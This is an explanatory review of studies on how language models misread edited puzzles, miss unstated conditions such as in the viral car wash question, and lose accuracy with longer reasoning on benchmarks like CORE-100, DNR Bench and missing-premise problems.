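A model can write out its reasoning and still not notice that it is solving the wrong puzzle. A river-crossing problem from Unpuzzles shows how this can happen. Four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg. Their boat carries 100 kg in the original, so they need several trips, but it carries 300 kg in the easy version, so they need only one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kg was within the limit, but then wrote that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg". It planned a series of trips in which someone always brings the boat back, and argued that the group needed at least five crossings.

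This suggests an account with four links, some better supported than others.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| The wording brings up a familiar solution | Good |
| The model sets aside the condition that conflicts with it | Good for some models |
| Later steps build on the familiar version | Partial |
| Checking compares the answer with that version too | Mostly examples |

The retold puzzles and the remembered riddles support the first link. A model sometimes misreads the edited question and restates the familiar problem from its first line, as o1 did with Linda. But Jang and colleagues found that this wasn't the usual reason for Qwen's failures. They had an AI judge read the first 15 paragraphs of each response to see whether the model had understood the edited conditions. With built-in reasoning on, Qwen3-32B had understood them 96.3% of the time, but it answered only 38.3% of the questions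 it had understood correctly.

The model often then explains the condition away. In one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, Fibonacci's breeding rabbits become a pair that is "permanently infertile", so the population stays the same. A reasoning model took this to mean temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway. In another puzzle, o1 had to count the ducks when two are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. It decided that "Chicken" was one duck's nickname, and so gave the original riddle's answer of three instead of five.

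Some wrong answers are partly due to the wording of the question. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended chance of a head-on collision is 0, because they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude answered 3/4, which is right if each ant picks its direction at random. "Randomly" makes no sense if there is only one direction to pick, and a person might well assume that the question contained a mistake.

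Once the model has written down the familiar version, its next words depend on that version too. After it writes that four people can't cross together, a plan for several trips is a natural continuation. Written steps are most useful for carrying out a plan, and here they help the model carry out a wrong one.

Jang and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing each paragraph of a response with the solutions to the original and edited questions. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. That fits the account but doesn't establish it, since a response that ends in the original answer is bound to look more like the original solution towards the end. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that 17 to 20% of the faulty premises in five models' reasoning came from a mistake in an earlier step. They used GPT-4o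 to classify the errors, and its classifications matched those of human annotators only 71% of the time.

Jang and colleagues ran a more direct test by stopping the reasoning early on 34 AIME competition problems with edited conditions. Qwen3-32B solved 29.6% of them when it could reason freely and 51.5% when they stopped it after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. The later reasoning must have turned a good number of right answers into wrong ones. A token limit does not solve the problem, however, because it cut accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

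There is less evidence about why checking fails. At the end of the river-crossing answer, Claude checks whether five crossings are necessary, but it assumes that not everyone can cross at once. It would have had to go back to the question to catch the error. The longer prompt in *PHANTOM RECALL* instructed models to do that and to test their answer against the original problem. Qwen still got almost 44% of the variants wrong with this prompt, though nobody counted how many of those were recall errors.

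## The car wash question and unstated conditions

The easy versions of famous puzzles state the fact that makes the familiar answer wrong, but models often ignore it. Questions with a hidden constraint omit that fact, so the model has to infer it. In early 2026, most models failed the best-known example, a question about a trip to a car wash. A prompt that made one model name its task first corrected the mistake. On a wider set of such questions, though, "Think step by step" made almost no difference.

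### One question put to 53 models

In February 2026 someone posted a question on the social network Mastodon about wanting to wash a car. It continued, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to the same paper. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* says sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

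Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, soon tested 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) reports that 11 models chose "drive" on a single run, but only five did so on all ten runs of a second test.

| Right answers in ten runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
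| 8 | GLM-5, Grok 4.1 with reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4), Kimi K2 Thinking (2) and GPT-OSS-120B (1) |
| 0 | 33 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 without reasoning, and every Llama and Mistral model |

Correct answers weren't always based on the unstated condition. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. On the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, may simply have had a bias towards driving.

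Other models mentioned the condition and still got the answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, although the car would still be at home. Models given edited puzzles explained away the deciding fact in much the same way.

Built-in reasoning raised Grok 4.1's score from 0 to 8 out of 10. It helped Kimi K2 much less, whose Thinking version got 2 and whose Instruct version got 0. Wunderlich left every model on its default settings, so some of the others may have done little or no reasoning before answering.

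Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, with two buttons to choose from, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better. The human figure probably includes some careless clicks, since nobody had to give a reason.

### Naming the task first

Jo develops a job-interview coaching program called InterviewMate and noticed that it answered "drive" to the car wash question when other chatbots answered "walk". Its system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a user's message, included STAR, a method for structuring interview answers. The model had to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order.

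To find out whether STAR was responsible, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six system prompts. The distance was now 100 metres.

| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
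| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user included her car's model and its location in her driveway. These facts were enough to answer correctly, but Claude still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. STAR worked far better without adding any facts.

Jo attributes the improvement to the Task line. In all 17 successes with the role and STAR alone, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. Once Claude has written that the car has to get to the car wash, driving is the natural continuation. If Jo is right, the written steps improved the plan as well as its execution. But the wording of the Task line may also have reflected an answer that Claude was already likely to give, and Jo didn't test whether changing the line would change the answer.

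The experiment didn't test "think step by step", so it can't show whether naming the task works better than writing out steps in general. The adviser's role seems to have included an instruction to think problems through carefully, but the role made the responses longer and produced no right answers.

When Claude recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed that way. Claude corrected itself at least 95% of the time without STAR, but corrected only two of its four mistakes with STAR. Jo suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon because later text builds on it, but four mistakes are too few to establish this.

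### The same method in a longer prompt

A few weeks later, InterviewMate itself was answering "walk". Its system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, with STAR somewhere in the middle. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared this prompt with the first study's ten-line prompt, using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking (Claude's built-in reasoning mode) turned off.

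With the short prompt, Claude recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With the long prompt, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials when the user's profile described a candidate for a job at Anthropic, and in 6 of 20 when the profile described a candidate for a job at OpenAI.

The long prompt also included instructions to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo thinks such instructions made Claude give its conclusion before its reasoning. In a separate test with another profile, Claude began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. As in Wei and colleagues' 2022 test, reasoning that comes after the answer cannot influence it.

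The scored trials fit this explanation less well than that example does. If the order were the only problem, Claude should still have mentioned the condition later. Jo's automatic check found it in none of the 20 responses with the Anthropic profile and in only seven with the OpenAI profile. The word limit or the pretence of a job interview may have kept Claude from considering the condition at all. Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

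Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so some of the improvement from Sonnet 4.5's 85% to the short prompt's perfect score may be due to the newer model. Both studies used one question, for which driving was always the right answer, and one family of models. Their results therefore don't show whether a prompt makes a model notice the condition or just recommend driving more often.

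### How distance affects an immediate answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out to make that distinction. They began by measuring how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking at different distances. The models wrote no text for this test. The researchers put the word "Final:" after the question and calculated how likely each model was to continue with either answer:

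s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. A score of 4.9, for example, means "walk" is about 134 times as likely as "drive", since e^4.9 is about 134.

Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to wash the car and to buy coffee. Walking makes sense for coffee when the shop is near, but a model that fully accounted for the hidden constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance.

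| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip affected all seven models. In each, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower. At 10 metres, changing the purpose from buying coffee to washing the car lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 3.5, but only a drop of more than 8.4 would have changed its answer. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by only 3.0, which was enough to change its answer because the model had little preference for walking to begin with. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the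 decision but does not determine it.

The similarity between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fall as the distance grows and would correlate even if a model understood the constraint. Such a model could reasonably become more certain about driving to a car wash 50 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, and the curve alone can't show that it did so for the wrong reason. Its other results do support the researchers' view, since it chose driving in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test.

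Because the sweep scores an immediate answer, it describes the preference a model starts with. Written reasoning might strengthen that preference or overturn it.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

For the rest of the study, Li and colleagues used questions that any chatbot could answer. Their first set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts, including the car wash question and a version in which the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is the right answer. The two versions also differ in several other words, so if a chatbot's answer changes between them, it is hard to tell why.

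The second set, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of questions that differ by a single fact. In one pair, one version involves a couch and the other a lamp. The easy option is possible with the lamp but not with the couch, which is too heavy to carry. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to agree on the better choice.

The researchers call a model selective if it chooses the more demanding option when the condition holds and drops it when the condition is gone. Selectivity is

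S = P(constrained choice, condition holds) − P(same choice, condition removed)

Each model answered every question seven times. As an invented example, suppose a model chose the demanding option all seven times for the couch and three times for the lamp. Its selectivity on that pair would be 7/7 − 3/7, or 0.57. A model that always chose the demanding option would score 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get every couch question right.

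Ten models took the test in July 2026. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers in which they chose the demanding option.

| Model | Condition holds | Condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
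| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Every model chose the demanding option when it wasn't needed more often than it missed a condition that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none, so it would rank first on a test containing only questions with a condition. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it chose the demanding option in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it.

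Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than people. The differences among the top scores are too small to support a ranking, because the 95% confidence intervals of the top four models all include the human score. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters who produced it had mostly agreed.

The researchers also found that an AI judge can spoil this kind of test. When they had GPT-5.4 grade models' answers with a note describing the constraint from the version where it applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. For the main results, they used a simple program to extract each choice.

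### What "Think step by step" changed

Four of the models answered the pairs again with an instruction added at the start. The instruction was to think step by step before giving a final answer, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. The table shows the change in selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
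|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 from breaking down the goal was the only statistically significant improvement among these twelve planned comparisons after correction for the number of tests. The confidence intervals for "Think step by step" make a gain of more than about 0.05 unlikely for any of the four models.

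"Think step by step" raised R1's share of demanding choices by 0.017 when the condition held and by 0.013 when it didn't. A test that included only questions where the condition held would have shown a small improvement. A fourth instruction, which told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, had a much larger effect. R1 chose the demanding option needlessly far more often, and its selectivity fell by 0.311. Li and colleagues left this instruction out of their twelve comparisons because it hints at what the test measures.

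Some models scored too high to improve much, but GPT-5.4 missed about 8% of the conditions that applied, and "Think step by step" recovered only 0.4 points of that. When the question stated the condition instead, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from about 92% to 97%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%. The models could mostly use a condition once it was stated, but telling them to think step by step did little to help them identify it themselves.

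These results show the effect of adding the instruction, but they can't show whether reasoning itself helps. All four models ran on their default reasoning settings both with and without the instruction, and R1 reasons at length by default. On ordinary questions, too, the instruction adds little if a model already reasons in writing.

The answer format also limits what the experiment can show. Models had to give their choice, A or B, on the first line, so any steps they wrote afterward could not affect it. Only reasoning done before the visible answer could help. Jo's long prompt may have caused the same problem by encouraging Claude to put its conclusion first.

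That could explain why one of the instructions did better on the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where models answered in their own words. Listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, by 10.6 points where the condition applied and by 12.1 where it didn't. Paired scoring alone therefore doesn't account for the different result, although Li and colleagues present the gain as an example of a fix that looks effective until it is scored on pairs. They also point out that the two sets differ in format and in how their pairs were made.

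The criticism applies better to Llama 4 Scout, which improved from 51.2% to 57.8% overall. It gained 29.8 points on questions without the condition but lost 9.9 points on those the instruction was supposed to help with.

### Conditions of presence

The car wash question belongs to a group in which some object has to be at the destination. Sixteen of the CORE-100 pairs are in this group, and they account for most of the missed conditions. When the condition applied, the ten models together answered correctly 73% of the time on these pairs and between 92% and nearly 100% of the time on the other groups, such as those where a shop doesn't offer the service or another step has to come first.

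Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 69%, GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout got 28%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

GPT-5.4's low score is surprising because the model answered the car wash question itself correctly in a later poll by Opper. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude and Kimi also chose driving in that poll, while Sonar Pro chose walking. Newer models may have seen the viral question in their training data and learned its answer without the general idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern when it solved the published Alice problem but not a close variant. The poll is weak evidence, though, since each model had one vote and could read the others' arguments.

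Opper's other polls also record one vote per model, and their results conflict. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll of about 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes are for walking. One of them is from GLM-5, which had chosen driving in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs. In another poll, five of six models choose driving, including GPT-5.2, which had chosen walking every time in February.

### Impossible tasks with many numbers

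*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested 12 models, including two newer ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It gave them 1,145 tasks that can't work as described but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a worker has to move 300 kg of sand by hand using an open funnel, carrying up to 8 kg per trip, and each trip costs 8 yuan. A model that accepts the setup calculates 38 trips and a total of 304 yuan, but the sand would run straight out of the funnel.

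A response passed only if it identified the problem early and declined to make the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 44.5% and GPT-5.4 41.2%. The other eight models passed less than 30% of the time, with MiniMax-M2.7 lowest at 8.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of the time.

These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the tasks until a group of four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got them wrong. The marking was also strict. A model failed if it began calculating before it noticed the problem, or if it pointed out the problem at once but still supplied the numbers. The second kind of response might be quite useful to someone who could block the funnel's outlet.

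Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went along with the task 86.2% of the time even after recognising the problem. That percentage excludes every case in which the model recognised the problem and declined. With those cases included, their figures imply a rate of about 56%.

The researchers also argue that the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. When they asked four models directly whether the impossible step could work, the models correctly rejected it in 90 to 97% of cases. But they asked each model only about tasks where it had already spotted the problem and carried on anyway, so the result can't show what the models knew in the cases where they never objected.

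Wu and colleagues tried three added prompts on two models, and the prompts made a large difference to both. They define "failed outright" as the model raising no objection.

| Added prompt | GLM-5.1 passed | GLM-5.1 failed outright | DeepSeek V4 Pro passed | DeepSeek V4 Pro failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check first that the tools and conditions are suitable | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
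| Step 1: judge feasibility. Step 2: stop or continue | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning that the premise may be impossible | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The gains are much bigger than those on CORE-100, but all the tasks were impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Without some workable tasks in the set, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object. Warning prompts also helped on edited puzzles, but by 10 points at most.

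The prompt that forced a step-by-step check produced the fewest outright failures but also the smallest rise in passes. With this prompt, the models raised the problem almost every time, but more than half the time they still didn't handle it as the test required. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and continued without using it.

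## Questions on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In most of the cases so far, written steps either helped or made no difference. The clearest exception was a set of edited classic puzzles, on which three of four models did much worse with built-in reasoning switched on. There are other questions that a model answers correctly at once but gets wrong after reasoning. Researchers found most of the known examples by looking for them, so the examples are poor evidence of how often reasoning lowers accuracy, but they give some idea of why it does.

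### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

People do some tasks worse when they think in words. For instance, someone who has just described a face may find it harder to pick that face out from a set of similar ones. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models six such tasks from psychology. They expected thinking in words to hurt models' performance on three of the tasks, as it does people's, because the difficulty comes from putting the material into words or looking for a simple rule. They expected no harm on the other three, because the human difficulty comes from something models don't share, such as a small working memory.

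In the first task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. Half of the new strings do, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

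The study's headline drop of 36.3 points compares two different models. On 440 of the problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting scored 62.5%, apparently on the same problems, so a drop of 31.5 points remains when the model stays the same.

The second task was to recognise a face among five that matched in hair, eye colour, age group and other features. All six models scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

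The third task shows most clearly how longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could label them all correctly by looking up the earlier feedback for each colour. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it needed 12.5 and tended to stick at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give. The right labels were in the prompt, but the model seems to have reasoned its way to a rule instead of using them.

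In the 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report mixed effects on the other three tasks. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell 5 points on the same set. Step-by-step reasoning mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, and it made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

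### Simple questions that look complicated

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Don't Reason", contains 150 prompts that look as if they need working out but that a person can usually deal with in a sentence. The table shows the five kinds of prompt, with invented examples for the first and fourth. The scores are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, and DeepSeek-R1.

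| Kind | Example | Right response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reference | What does page 4 of the (non-existent) Halvorsen report recommend? | There seems to be no such report | 72% | 96% | 0% |
| Indifferent | A friend is modelling how a black hole bends light. Anyway, how are you? | Answer only the last part | 84% | 80% | 4% |
| Mathematics | Frosting and glaze share 80 ml of milk equally, and the frosting uses 70 ml. How much is in the glaze? | The numbers contradict each other | 16% | 0% | 0% |
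| Redundant | Is my father's son's father my father? | The question needs no answer | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Unanswerable | Lily's child runs a concert stall near Cedar Road. What colour are the stage curtains? | Nobody could tell from this | 42% | 12% | 0% |

GPT-4o got 89 of the 150 questions right and R1 got one. But these scores come from a test with a 1,000-token limit, and R1 often needs more than that to finish, so its zeros partly reflect the length of its responses. When Bamgbose and colleagues removed the limit and added instructions, such as not answering a question that has no answer, R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average.

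The reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, whose response length the researchers treat as the amount needed. With the instructions, they wrote 2 to 20 times as many. On the full version of the milk problem, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 pointed out the contradiction almost at once, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens of attempts to get round it. On the curtain question, a smaller distilled model repeated 120 times a passage about which colours go with which numbers.

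Some of the marking is debatable. The researchers describe the redundant questions as a test of whether a model can find the core question and ignore unnecessary details, yet they marked any attempt to answer as wrong. A model that answered "yes" to the question about the father would have failed.

Accuracy fell as responses got longer, but that could be because the trickiest prompts led to the longest responses. Varying one model's reasoning effort is a better test. GPT-OSS-120B got 58 prompts right at low effort, 56 at medium and 61 at high, so extra reasoning did not cause the errors, at least for this model.

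### Making the same model reason for longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled method, they asked Claude and the open-weight models for different amounts of reasoning, using a token budget and a keyword ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort. In the natural method, they had a model answer each question five times without specifying how long to reason, ranked the five responses by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest responses across all questions with that of the longest. Every question appears at every rank, so differences in question difficulty can't explain lower accuracy among the longer responses.

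One task is to count two fruits. The prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. In between are one to five distractors full of numbers, such as a 40% chance that the apple is a Fuji (an invented example).

| Model | Asked to reason more | Longest compared with shortest of five responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | From nearly 100% to 85–90% | A similar fall |
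| DeepSeek-R1 | Little change | From 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | Little change | A slight fall |

R1's collapse is the most striking result here, but Opus 4's smaller fall is better evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. A model may write a long response because it is already confused, and the confusion rather than the length may cause the errors. Logic-grid puzzles give some reason to suspect this. When Gema and colleagues asked Opus 4 for more reasoning, it did better on the puzzles overall, although accuracy dipped at some middling lengths. Yet among its five natural responses, the longest were the least accurate. The same doubt applies to *Lost in the Noise*, which used the natural method on four benchmarks. Longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two, but they were less accurate on all four when the prompt contained misleading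 text.

In the counting task, the models' written reasoning suggests that they go wrong by trying to use every number in the prompt. They started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors. Irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp led to a similar mistake, but in the counting task a model that hardly reasons avoids it.

OpenAI's models were mostly unaffected by the distractors but had trouble with familiar wording. Another version of the task uses prompts that imitate a famous paradox. For example, a prompt might give the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then ask how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions as their reasoning budgets grew. Adding distractors raised accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues think this is because the extra text made the paradox harder to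 recognise. If so, the models were making the same kind of recall error that edited puzzles cause. For o3, this explanation is a guess based on the scores, because OpenAI doesn't show the model's full reasoning.

A third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predict grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Including 8 or 16 example students with their grades in the prompt largely fixed this.

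### Questions with no answer

If a problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it, the right response is to say so. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. In one, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total, which can't be worked out without the length of a sprint.

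| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Said it couldn't be answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The two Qwen models make the fairest comparison, since both developers started from the same base model. The one trained on R1's reasoning wrote about ten times as much about the defective problems and caught the defect roughly half as often. When the prompt contained only the question "What is the value of a?", R1 generated thousands of tokens before answering 2. But o1 did better than any of the models without reasoning training, so reasoning at length doesn't necessarily make a model worse at catching defects.

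Reasoning models often noticed the missing fact early but carried on, guessing at what the user might have meant. Noticing the gap and acting on it appear to be separate abilities, and the results in *TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) help to separate them. Its problems are chains of prices. For example, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs, so an egg is $8 and the sandwich is $11. Removing any of these facts makes the last price impossible to work out. The prompt told models to say when a problem lacked information. The table shows how often they invented an answer anyway.

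| Links in the chain | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o3-mini with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 44.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 25.2% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 25.6% | 3.0% |

The reasoning model, o3-mini, did far worse than GPT-4o on short chains and far better on long ones, where reasoning helped because the chains take work to check. On short chains, o3-mini tended to notice that a fact was missing and then assume one. Six worked examples, three of them unanswerable, almost stopped this, while GPT-4o still invented answers to half of the longest problems. Ouyang tested answerable problems only without examples, so the examples may also have made o3-mini reject some of those.

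Later work points to training as the cause. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with versions tuned only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions were noticeably worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones. They identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. People in the same study spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

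The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had determined whether it had enough information. The models' success at declining unanswerable questions rose by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter, while their other answers were not much worse. This makes sense if ordinary training uses mostly problems that have answers, because a model then gets no reward for saying that a problem has none.

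### How the researchers chose these questions

The questions were largely picked to make reasoning look bad, and the researchers are open about this. Liu and colleagues tested their way of picking tasks and found that their 50 comparisons showed significantly more and larger losses in accuracy than 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' broad survey. Bamgbose and colleagues began with prompts that could set off excessive reasoning and used them as models for the rest. Gema and colleagues built their tasks after finding that longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic sets, including GSM8K and Shi and colleagues' 2023 problems with irrelevant sentences.

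*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) starts from the observation that extra computation usually helps on hard problems, but warns against treating all extra computation alike, since a model can use it to extend one line of reasoning, produce many solutions and vote, or search through partial solutions. The loss of accuracy described in this section comes from extending one line of reasoning.

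A harder test of the reply is whether reasoning also helps on easy questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of these, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It too selects for failure, keeping only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong, but it doesn't select for harm from reasoning. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the main score gives a model credit for a group only if it answers each question correctly four times out of four.

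By this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high. Nearly all of its gain came from questions involving text and symbols. It rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on questions about arithmetic, sorting and following rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on purely visual ones. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of all wrong answers to models solving a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise. They used an AI judge, so the figure is approximate, but the failures in this section look like a small part of what now goes wrong on easy questions.

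### Whether models adjust their effort

Ideally a model would think briefly about the apple and the orange and at length about a hard proof. By late 2026, some of the strongest models seem to come closer to this. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in *Humanity's First Exam*, 92.4%, and used an average of only 204 thinking tokens even at its highest setting. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, used 1,545 and scored 25.6%. Astra's few tokens mattered, because at low effort it lost between 18 and 20 points. Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852 at its highest setting and did just as well at low effort, so the additional thinking evidently gained it nothing on these questions. (Companies count tokens differently, so Astra's total isn't comparable with Neon's.)

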